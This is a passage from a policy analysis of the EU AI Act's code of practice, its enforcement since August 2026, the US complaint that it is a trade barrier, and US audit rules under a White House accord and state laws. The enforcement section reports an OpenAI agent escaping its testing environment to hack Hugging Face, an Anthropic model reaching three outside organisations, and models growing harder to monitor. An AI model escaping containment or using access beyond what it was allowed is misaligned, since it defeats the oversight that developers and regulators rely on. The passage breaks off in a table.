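A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model could qualify, but a new flagship that is much better at hacking could not, at least for cyberattacks. Oddly, a model on sale before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if no outsider ever tested it.

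The second exemption applies when the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. It must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. If it appoints none, it can go ahead, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risks. Although there are probably too few good evaluators for some risks, this exemption gives a developer less reason to offer terms that would attract them.

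A signatory that uses either exemption must justify it in the model report, so the AI Office can object. After release, unless the first exemption applies, signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They cannot normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 working days.

### Who signed

In September 2026, the Commission's list of companies that had signed the whole code had 21 names, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the European developer Mistral AI. Euronews (2025) had counted 26 early signatories in August 2025, and the Commission did not explain the difference in its list.

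Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. TechInformed reports that xAI criticised the rest of the code for "overreach".

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. According to Euronews, the company complained that the code would hold back innovation and thought Europe had chosen "the wrong path" on AI. Meta is still subject to the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers is on the list of signatories, but the Act also applies to them if they offer their models in the EU.

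### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could ask for cooperation but could not punish anyone. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can also fine a company just for refusing to answer its questions.

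The Commission has mostly asked questions so far. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports more than 30 recipients but dates the letters to 1 September. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

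By then the Commission had two serious incidents to deal with. During the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told reporters that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

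The AI Office found the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient and sent the companies formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked further questions in November about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

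In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had not announced any fine or restriction.

Any such case would be legally difficult because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The code helps the Commission more than the Act here, because its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. The code's security measures also include isolating models so that they cannot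 escape. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act, so the broader promise may not be enforceable by itself.

Enforcement also relies heavily on what companies choose to tell the AI Office. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups and supporters including the computer scientist Stuart Russell point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results.

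### Did developers change what they do?

There is good reason to expect a Brussels effect here, more than for hiring tools. A frontier developer, which trains the most capable models, has little reason to pay for a second model for markets with laxer rules, and its test results for Europe are just as useful elsewhere. When the code came out, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that it might shape global expectations.

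Companies were doing some of what the code describes before it appeared. Several began to publish safety frameworks in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Sixteen companies promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four joined them later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025. In the month the code appeared, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched existing company practices to its measures. So if a company that signed the code has a framework, that is not evidence that the code caused it.

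*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed scores. It rates the twelve published frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossibly strict criteria don't fully explain the low scores.

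The six companies that signed the full code average about 22% on these scores, and the five that signed none of it average about 16%. The difference comes entirely from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose frameworks at the time dated from May and April 2025, before the code. The other four signatories average 16%, the same as the companies that refused or never signed.

Seven experts graded nine companies for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The index is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger AI safety rules. The table shows these grades alongside those from winter 2025 and the framework scores.

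| Developer | Signed the code? | Framework score, 2025 | Index, winter 2025 | Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes (Google) | 20% | C | C |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No published framework | Not graded | F |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | 16% | D | F |
| Meta | No | 21% | D | D+ |
| DeepSeek | No | No published framework | D | F |

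The scores in the table offer no evidence that the code improves practice. The only company that improved is Meta, which refused to sign the code, and the lowest score belongs to Mistral, which signed all of it. I would not draw strong conclusions from this, since the index covers far more than the code does and the 2026 edition added indicators on safety incidents and military use. Mistral may also have given the AI Office a framework that it never published.

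Some written commitments became weaker after the code appeared. The summer index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds, some citing what competitors might do. All but Meta had signed the code, which forbids them to proceed when risks are unacceptable. That duty still formally binds them, but each company sets its own test of acceptable risk. In August 2025, weeks after signing the safety chapter, xAI published the final version of its framework, removing specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft.

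Other changes were in line with the code. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The timing suggests that regulation had some influence, but it doesn't show which jurisdiction's rules were responsible. California's law on frontier models also requires large developers to publish frameworks, and Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for it in December 2025. Meta rejected the European code but had to prepare for California's law, so the law may better explain its improvement.

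Outside testing shows a similar pattern. In mid-2025, only three of seven companies reported substantial tests for dangerous capabilities, according to an index that a Chinese website reposted as the Future of Life Institute's *AI安全指数*. By the next edition (*FLI AI安全指数*), xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai were also sharing more about how they assessed risks, and only one of them had signed the safety chapter. The reviewers still considered outside reviews far from independent.

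*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that public reporting on outside audits was inconsistent, and cites analyses that found its quality had declined. Developers' published reports often mentioned outside evaluators without naming them or explaining their methods. The confidential model reports could contain much more, so practice may have improved in ways that only the AI Office can see.

All these studies also end before the Commission gained its powers, so they show what companies did when the code was new and nobody could fine them. A later comparison could look quite different, but it will be hard to interpret because a White House accord of September 2026 also promises outside auditors.

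### Products kept out of Europe

Some companies have kept products out of Europe instead. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, barred EU residents and EU-based companies from using the models that process images. Its licence for Llama 4 in April 2025 had a similar exclusion. Both licences came before the code. Meta blamed the unpredictability of European regulation, but it was also in a dispute with European privacy regulators over training AI on its users' posts, which explains the exclusions at least as well.

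Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU in 2024 and released them there the following spring. It cited a competition law that requires large platforms to work with rivals' products. Both cases show that companies can treat the European market separately when they want to, but neither shows that safety testing drove a model out of Europe. Releasing a frontier model in Europe a few months late would be much cheaper than training a second version.

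Europeans can also lose access to models because of US government decisions. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Claude Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security. Developers also withhold some of their strongest models from the general public in every country. Attributing a model's absence from Europe to the code requires knowing that the developer released it elsewhere and why it left Europe out. In September, the Commission declined to say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU.

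## The American complaint that EU rules are a trade barrier

OpenAI and Anthropic, which the Commission may soon investigate, are American, as are most developers of the largest models. The US government has listed the AI Act as a foreign trade barrier since 2025. The Act costs American companies money, but trade law allows expensive rules unless they treat foreign companies worse than domestic ones or restrict trade more than their purpose requires.

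### The official list

By 31 March each year, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) must send the president and Congress a National Trade Estimate, a catalogue of foreign barriers to American exports. USTR compiles it from information supplied by embassies, other agencies and public comments (USTR, 2026). The definition of a barrier is broad, covering any law, policy or practice that distorts or undermines fair competition, and the 2026 edition describes barriers in 63 markets, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026).

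The 2026 edition names the AI Act as a barrier, as the 2025 edition did. *Trump's Updated "Special Book"* (St. Louis, 2026) reports that the new edition also names the AI policies of five other jurisdictions, mostly because they favour local industry. Japan subsidises domestic AI, for example, and Korea and Ecuador have public purchasing rules that USTR dislikes. These are more familiar trade complaints, since a subsidy helps domestic firms by design, whereas the AI Act gives no such help to a European developer like Mistral.

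An entry in the catalogue has no legal effect, and USTR does not have to show that a listed country has broken any rule. The 2026 edition also includes halal certification in several Muslim countries, Indonesia's tests for heavy metals in cosmetics, and safety rules for imported infant formula.

The report's contents also depend on who is in office. The 2024 edition, under President Biden, left out the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for very large online platforms. It acknowledged that countries have a sovereign right to regulate for legitimate public purposes. In 2025 the Trump administration put both laws back, although the GDPR had not become more restrictive, and added the AI Act. The industry group NetChoice (2025) approved of these changes.

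The consumer group Public Citizen, where St. Louis works, asked USTR to drop the AI Act from the 2026 edition. Public Citizen's *Comments to USTR on the National Trade Estimate Report* calls the catalogue a "corporate hit list" of public-interest rules and wants it limited to measures such as tariffs, quotas and import licences. That would be too narrow, because a safety rule can apply to everyone and still obstruct trade for no good reason, as when four countries each insist on their own assessment of the same product. But Public Citizen is right that a rule's inclusion in the catalogue is poor evidence that it obstructs trade without good reason.

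### Seven developers out of twelve

The think tank ITIF, which favours light regulation of technology and receives some of its funding from technology companies, has made a more detailed case. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, argues that the Act's heaviest duties fall on general-purpose models and high-risk systems, and that American companies are major suppliers of both. Nagrath cites data from the research group Epoch AI showing that, of the 12 developers that have probably trained a model above the Act's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP, seven are American and one is European. American chatbots receive more than 95% of Europe's chatbot traffic, while Chinese ones receive 0.03%.

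These figures show that American companies sell a lot of AI in Europe, but they can't show discrimination. Suppose, for example, that 80 American and 20 European AI products compete in Europe, that half of each group pose a serious risk, and that compliance costs €1 million per product.

| | American products | European products |
|---|---|---|
| On sale | 80 | 20 |
| Posing a serious risk | 40 | 10 |
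| Total cost if every risky product must comply | €40 million | €10 million |
| Total cost if the law exempts eight of the risky European products | €40 million | €2 million |

The American companies pay €40 million under both the fair law and the unfair one. The two laws differ in how they treat comparable European products, so judging the EU rules requires comparing the duties of European and American developers. Europe's one developer above the threshold has the same duties as the seven American ones. The other four developers, from outside Europe and the US, also have the same duties if they offer their models in the EU.

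Nagrath writes that Chinese companies face no comparable burden because they have so few European users. This is true of their total compliance costs for high-risk systems, since they sell fewer of them in Europe. It is less true of a frontier model, because much of the cost is testing and documentation, which a developer must do whether it has a hundred European customers or a million. The Chinese advantage comes from selling less in Europe, and an American company could get the same advantage by selling less there.

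Direct compliance costs may not be very large for the biggest companies. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) told USTR that the Act and several other EU laws each cost, or are likely to cost, major American technology firms more than $100 million a year. If Microsoft alone paid $100 million, that would be 0.04% of its revenue. ICLE expects much larger losses from delayed products and forgone innovation, which are harder to measure.

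Nagrath puts more weight on fines. The Act sets their ceiling as a share of a company's worldwide turnover, including businesses that have nothing to do with AI. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, and projected annual AI revenue of $13 billion:

$$\frac{13}{281.7} \approx 4.6\%$$

The Act's 7% ceiling, which would be $19.7 billion for Microsoft, applies only to banned practices such as social scoring. For most other breaches, including those of the rules on general-purpose models, the ceiling is 3%:

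$$0.03 \times \$281.7\ \text{billion} \approx \$8.5\ \text{billion}$$

That is about 65% of the AI revenue. If the ceiling were based only on AI revenue, it would be $0.39 billion, so including all revenue makes it about 22 times higher. The $13 billion is a projection from January 2025, and AI's share of Microsoft's revenue has probably grown since, which would lower the multiple.

So a fine could be very large compared with the business that broke the rules, and a cautious company might delay a product because of it. But the multiple is high because Microsoft is diversified, not because it is American. A German industrial group with a small AI division is in the same position, while an American company that sells only AI would gain nothing from a ceiling based on AI revenue. There is also a reason to count total turnover, since a fine based on one small division might not deter a company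 with hundreds of billions in revenue. These figures are also ceilings, and an actual fine could be much lower.

### The tests in trade law

No government appears to have brought a formal WTO case against the AI Act. Governments have discussed AI rules in the committee that oversees the TBT Agreement, where members notify draft product rules so that others can comment. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) reports that several countries have notified rules on AI. The EU notified its draft of the Act in 2021. Even a formal case might not produce a final ruling, because the WTO has had no functioning appeals body since 2019, so a government that loses can leave the case unresolved by appealing.

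The WTO's tests are still a better measure of the complaint than the National Trade Estimate. Which WTO agreement applies depends on whether an AI system is a good or a service. The TBT Agreement covers goods, and a lift with AI in its safety system is plainly a good. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services, and a hiring tool that German employers use over the internet looks more like a service. Downloaded software is harder to classify, and WTO members have argued about it since the 1990s. Da Fonseca Azevedo treats it as an open question whether AI fits the TBT Agreement at all.

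A government challenging the Act would prefer to use the TBT Agreement, which forbids unnecessary restrictions on any product. GATS has no equally strong general necessity test, and its main rule on equal treatment applies only in sectors a member has agreed to open. The EU has opened computer services widely, so a complaint about unequal treatment could probably proceed under either agreement. A complaint that the Act is merely excessive would have much better prospects if it concerned products such as lifts rather than services such as chatbots.

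A rule can breach the WTO's equal-treatment requirement even if its wording is the same for foreign and domestic products. In 2012 the WTO's appeals body ruled against the United States for banning clove cigarettes, which came mostly from Indonesia, while allowing menthol cigarettes, which were mostly American. The ban applied regardless of where cigarettes were made, but in practice it separated foreign from domestic products almost exactly, and health concerns did not justify treating the two flavours differently.

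An American lawyer could try the same argument about the $10^{25}$ threshold if most European models fell just below it. ITIF makes a similar complaint about the DMA, whose thresholds it calls "reverse-engineered" to catch American companies. The argument is weaker for the AI Act because training compute is at least a rough guide to what a model can do. Smaller models also avoid the extra duties whether they are American or European, and the Commission can extend those duties to a dangerous model below the threshold.

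In response to American threats, European officials have said that their digital rules "apply equally and fairly to all companies", according to *Bursting AI bubble may be EU's "secret weapon" in clash with Trump*. This is nearly true of the AI Act. Only providers outside the EU must appoint a representative there, but this gives the authorities someone to contact and shouldn't cost much. The law firm King & Spalding, in *Reading Between the Lines*, sees a larger danger in recent Commission papers that treat foreign technology as a risk in itself. If that view led to extra obligations for foreign models, the American complaint would become much stronger.

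The TBT Agreement also forbids product rules that restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate objective. To win on this point, a complainant normally has to propose another measure that is less restrictive, realistic and just as protective. That would be difficult for hiring tools, because the Act already lets providers assess themselves. The EU came closest to conceding the point when it cited unjustified costs as a reason to delay the high-risk rules, but by then it was already acting to remove those costs.

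WTO members must also base their rules on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. The EU lost a case on this in 2002 because it had reserved the name "sardines" for one species, although an international standard allowed Peru to sell another species under that name with a qualifying word. The American side could similarly cite ISO/IEC 42001, and the EU would answer that this standard lets a company choose its own aims. That is a good answer for quality management, but it will be harder to judge for the technical standards still in draft because there are so many international standards on AI. In 2024 the main ISO and IEC committee on AI had 31 published standards and 36 in development, by da Fonseca Azevedo's count, and a complainant would have to show that one of them covers the same subject.

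The agreement's rules on foreign assessments are less strict. Members should accept these assessments "whenever possible", provided that they give equivalent assurance, and are encouraged but not required to negotiate mutual recognition agreements. This matters for face recognition, which usually needs a European assessor, but hardly matters for hiring tools or frontier models, which don't need one. A small American maker of face-recognition software therefore has a better trade complaint than Microsoft, although Microsoft's problem gets more attention.

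### Section 301 and the fine on Google

The United States can retaliate without first winning a case at the WTO. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows it to impose tariffs and other sanctions on countries whose practices it finds "unjustifiable", "unreasonable" or "discriminatory", if those practices also burden or restrict American commerce. A rule that treats everyone alike can still be found unreasonable. The statute counts services and investment as commerce, so it can cover rules on chatbots whether or not a chatbot is a good.

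USTR both investigates and makes the finding. USTR (2026) describes the process in a case about German drug prices. It takes advice from a committee of government agencies, opens the investigation and must ask the other government for consultations. Companies and others can then submit comments and speak at a public hearing. USTR opened the German case on 18 June 2026 and scheduled the hearing for September. In a case against Brazil, it published its finding on 1 June and announced action six weeks later.

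WTO members have agreed to take disputes to the WTO instead of judging them alone, so the EU could challenge a tariff imposed this way. The case might take years, and European exporters would pay the tariff in the meantime.

The US threat against EU digital rules grew gradually. In February 2025 a White House memorandum ordered a review of foreign taxes, fines and policies that affect American companies. Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025) reports that the memorandum's fact sheet specifically named the DMA and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content. In December 2025, after the EU fined the social network X, USTR threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies. TechRadar's *EU gears up for even more tough tech enforcement in 2026* reports that USTR named Mistral, SAP and Spotify, among others. Mistral was an odd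 choice if AI rules were part of the complaint, because it also has to follow the AI Act.

On 21 July 2026, 25 members of Congress asked President Trump to act against EU tech rules (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA for favouring its own services in search results and restricting app developers. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer complained that the EU's fines on Google now exceeded 2% of the EU budget, more than many member states contribute (Feng, 2026, *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*). On 24 July Trump announced a Section 301 investigation and predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and the complete reversal of the fines (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*).

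This episode did not directly concern the AI Act. Trump wrote about fines on Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon, none of them under the Act. The members of Congress had asked for an investigation of the DMA and the Digital Services Act, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*. In its statement supporting the investigation, ITIF named only the DMA, as it had in its detailed June proposal, *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). In March, however, ITIF (2026) had called for a case covering the full range of foreign digital policies it considers discriminatory, which could easily include the AI Act.

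USTR does not appear to have issued the formal notice that would open a case and define its scope. Its list of press releases from Trump's announcement to 19 November includes no such investigation (USTR), although it publicised the German and Vietnamese cases when they began. The findings that USTR (2026) published against 14 economies in November were about excess manufacturing capacity. A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could revive the threat and make the AI Act central to it.

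If tariffs do come, they may fall on companies outside the AI industry, such as French handbag makers. ITIF suggests targets such as European luxury goods, and warns that blanket tariffs would hurt American producers.

### What the trade agreements cover

The Trump administration has also asked other countries to accept American proof of safety, through what it calls agreements on reciprocal trade. By April 2026 it had signed nine, with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Malaysia and Taiwan. It signed another with Jordan in July. It had announced only frameworks with the EU, Japan, South Korea and several others.

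The framework with Argentina, published in November 2025 before the full agreement, shows how such a clause can work. Argentina agreed to admit American goods that meet US or international standards without further conformity assessment. It also agreed to accept the US Food and Drug Administration's approvals of medical devices. Exporters of these goods therefore don't have to meet Argentina's own rules.

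The clause covers some AI products, such as a scanner that uses AI to find tumours. The scanner is a medical device, so Argentina would accept its American approval. The clause would not obviously help a chatbot or a hosted hiring tool, because it applies to goods. The United States also has no federal certificate for hiring tools that Argentina could accept. A clause like this can get other countries to accept assessments that the United States requires, but if the United States requires none, the clause may simply prevent the other country from setting a floor.

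South Korea's promise fits AI services better. According to ITIF, its deal commits it not to discriminate against American companies in digital services policy. Korea could keep its AI Basic Act under that promise if it treated Korean and American developers alike, and it would not have to accept an American audit. CTA, the American consumer electronics association, wants the US government to go further and use the reciprocal trade talks to oppose foreign AI measures.

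The EU's commitments are vaguer. In their August 2025 joint statement, the EU and the United States foresee mutual recognition of car standards and refer to "unjustified digital trade barriers", but do not mention accepting American assessments of AI. Greer says the deal contains language on "no discrimination against US digital actors", according to Bloomberg's *Greer 'Disappointed' in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025). *U.S.-EU Trade Framework Outcome and Next Steps* (2026) notes that no binding legal text settles what the EU promised. The two sides read the deal differently. In May 2026 USTR welcomed European progress on removing tariffs but still wanted action on regulation, according to Reuters' *USTR welcomes EU progress on trade deal* (2026).

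### Why the EU delayed its own rules

American pressure may have influenced the EU's decision to postpone its high-risk rules. The White House memorandum came nine months before the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and the joint statement came three months before it. But the December threat and the Section 301 announcement came after the proposal.

European companies were pressing for relief too. RANE's *The Fate of the EU's Ambitious AI Act* (2025) describes a letter asking the EU to simplify its rules and take a more "innovation-friendly" approach. On 4 July 2025 a Commission spokesperson insisted that the Act would keep to its timetable, but four months later the Commission proposed to change it. A study commissioned by the European Parliament recorded growing doubts about the combined effect of the EU's many digital laws on European competitiveness. Business pressure also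 led the EU to cut back its laws on human rights and the environment in supply chains, though Washington complained that the cuts did not go far enough (Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc*, 2026).

The EU's choice of which rules to delay is better evidence of its motives than the dates are. The Omnibus postponed the rules for hiring tools and medical devices and moved machinery to a separate law, which matters a great deal to European manufacturers. It did not postpone the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models, a group in which ITIF counts seven American companies and one European company. If the EU had been conceding to Washington, it would probably have postponed that power first.

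American companies also sell high-risk systems and gain from the delay, so the American and European lobbies wanted some of the same things. Neither lobby had made the standards late, and the Commission would have had to deal with that problem anyway. European lobbying seems the likelier reason the Commission abandoned a timetable it had defended in July, but the evidence is circumstantial, and American pressure may have made the decision easier.

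## Outside auditors under the White House accord and US state laws

The US government asked America's leading AI developers to let outsiders check their safety work while it was objecting to Europe's rules. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Meta had refused to sign the EU's code of practice. Microsoft and Amazon signed the code but are not among the accord's signatories.

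### What the companies promised

The accord is two pages long and one of them holds the signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Most of the text appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company commits to four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
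2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. The four layers are voluntary for now, but the accord leaves room for Congress or regulators to make them compulsory later. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

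The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees the accord. It has no statutory authority (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it cannot fine a company that breaks its promise. In October it told developers to report incidents (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

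The White House published the accord's first dates on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could also hire its auditor a month before it has any standards to audit.

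### What the accord leaves open

The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. Suppose a developer designs a filter to block 90% of requests for help with cyberattacks, and it does. An auditor could truthfully report that the control works without anyone having decided whether 90% is enough.

The accord doesn't require a company to publish the auditor's report, or even a summary. It also doesn't give anyone the power to stop a release. The board committee has to see that the company fixes problems, but the company may release the model in the meantime. The federal government can intervene only outside the accord, as it did with Claude Fable 5 in June.

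Avani Desai is chief executive of Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and AI controls. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not specify who may carry out assessments, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Under the accord, a firm could help design a developer's controls, agree to examine only some of them, and then issue a favourable report. Customers might take that report as an endorsement of the whole system.

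Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, has a more commercial worry. Rules for auditors would protect the public, but also protect careful auditors from cheaper rivals who do the work badly, according to Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). Both firms sell audits, and Schellman already offers accredited ones, so stricter rules on who qualifies would probably bring them business. But the accord's text confirms Desai's objection.

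The industry may fill the gap itself. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let leading companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. This could produce usable rules quickly, but the companies would have a large say in who may audit them.

### What three states require

State law is firmer than the accord, though only one state requires an audit. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those with revenue, including affiliates, of more than $500 million in the previous year.

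*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires these developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. In that incident, the model must help with weapons of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. When developers release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how involved outside evaluators were, though they can apparently comply by disclosing that none were.

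An earlier draft required annual outside audits from 2030, but the enacted law does not. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, the late date would have given a young auditing industry time to grow.

SB 53 could still give the accord some legal force. A developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and a developer that doesn't follow its framework violates state law. If Google wrote a yearly audit into its framework and then skipped it, California could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Google could avoid the penalty by amending the framework first, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

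New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds it very similar to California's law in scope and substance. Neither law requires audits. The New York act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, so a large European or Chinese developer with users there may have to comply. This makes Washington's complaint about the AI Act slightly awkward, because American states now ask foreign developers for some of the same documents that Europe asks of American ones.

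Illinois added the audit in July 2026.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Largest penalty, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Largest penalty, repeat violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

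The Illinois law addresses several matters that the accord leaves open. The auditor must be independent and experienced and must get all the material it needs. The auditor reports on whether the developer followed its own framework, assesses internal controls and recommends improvements. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The state receives only the redacted copy, and the law gives no agency an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The audit does not test whether the framework is strict enough, so a developer that makes modest commitments could still get an excellent report.

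DLA Piper thinks the three laws are becoming a national standard in practice, because anyone in the country can read a framework that a developer publishes for California. Siegmann and Anderljung expected documentation to spread easily in this way. The laws set a floor for disclosure more than for safety, since they mainly require developers to publish and report.

### Whether the states accept other rules

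California has one clause that accepts proof of compliance with another government's rules. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The state can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal rule, and California treats it as complying with the state rule unless it breaks the federal one, which also violates California's law.

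The clause covers only incident reports. It does not extend to the EU or any other foreign government, so a report to the AI Office would not replace one to California. However, if the federal task force turned its October instruction into written guidance that was strict enough, California could designate it. The guidance would then bind developers who chose to follow it, even though it has no legal force of its own. DLA Piper's comparison mentions no similar clause in New York, though it also leaves out California's.

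The federal government may instead try to override the states. The National Policy Framework for AI (White House, 2026) asks Congress to replace burdensome state AI laws with a national standard. The state laws stand unless Congress or a court removes them. An override would help companies that dislike answering to several states. If it didn't include an audit rule, it could also remove the only outside audit that American law requires of frontier developers.

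### Licensed private verifiers

Some legislators want the state to license private bodies to audit AI companies. In the usual design, the government sets safety outcomes, and these independent verification organisations judge whether a company achieves them. Companies can choose whether to take part. *Bill spotlight* (Axios, 2025) explained that those that passed would get some protection from liability in exchange for meeting a higher standard of care.

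Supporters say this would bring in expertise that governments lack and give companies a reason to volunteer. But if a careless verifier passed a dangerous product, the same legal protection could leave an injured person with less compensation. Verifiers competing for clients would also have a reason to be lenient, unless the state watched them closely.

California's SB 813, which the advocacy group Fathom backed, stalled in 2025, and Fathom's co-founder then promised a new version with a different type of legal protection. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 in September 2026, along with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors (StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026)). The registry comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Neither law appears to require developers to hire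 an auditor.

Other states have done less. Virginia ordered a study of the idea in April 2026, which Fathom (2026) celebrated as a first. Connecticut's legislature passed a bill on verifiers, according to Fathom, and a Minnesota bill would create a licence for them. In Congress, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would make large frontier developers hire federally licensed verifiers. Fathom also announced that a House member from each party introduced the FRONTIER Act in July to build a competitive market of verifiers. Neither appears to have become law.

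California must certify its first verifiers by 1 January 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The same article describes how an auditor can depend on the company it investigates, a problem that a licence would not solve. When the research organisation METR investigated how OpenAI's agent came to hack Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI supplied free. The model METR used came from the same family as the one in the attack. METR may have been entirely independent in its judgement, but it could hardly have done this work without OpenAI's cooperation.

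### Four levels of assurance

An audit can range from three weeks of questions to permanent inspectors on site. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make such differences clear. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) led the work, and several co-authors belong to organisations that evaluate or certify AI, so they too could benefit if demand for audits grew.

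| Level | Access | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can miss | Rough cost |
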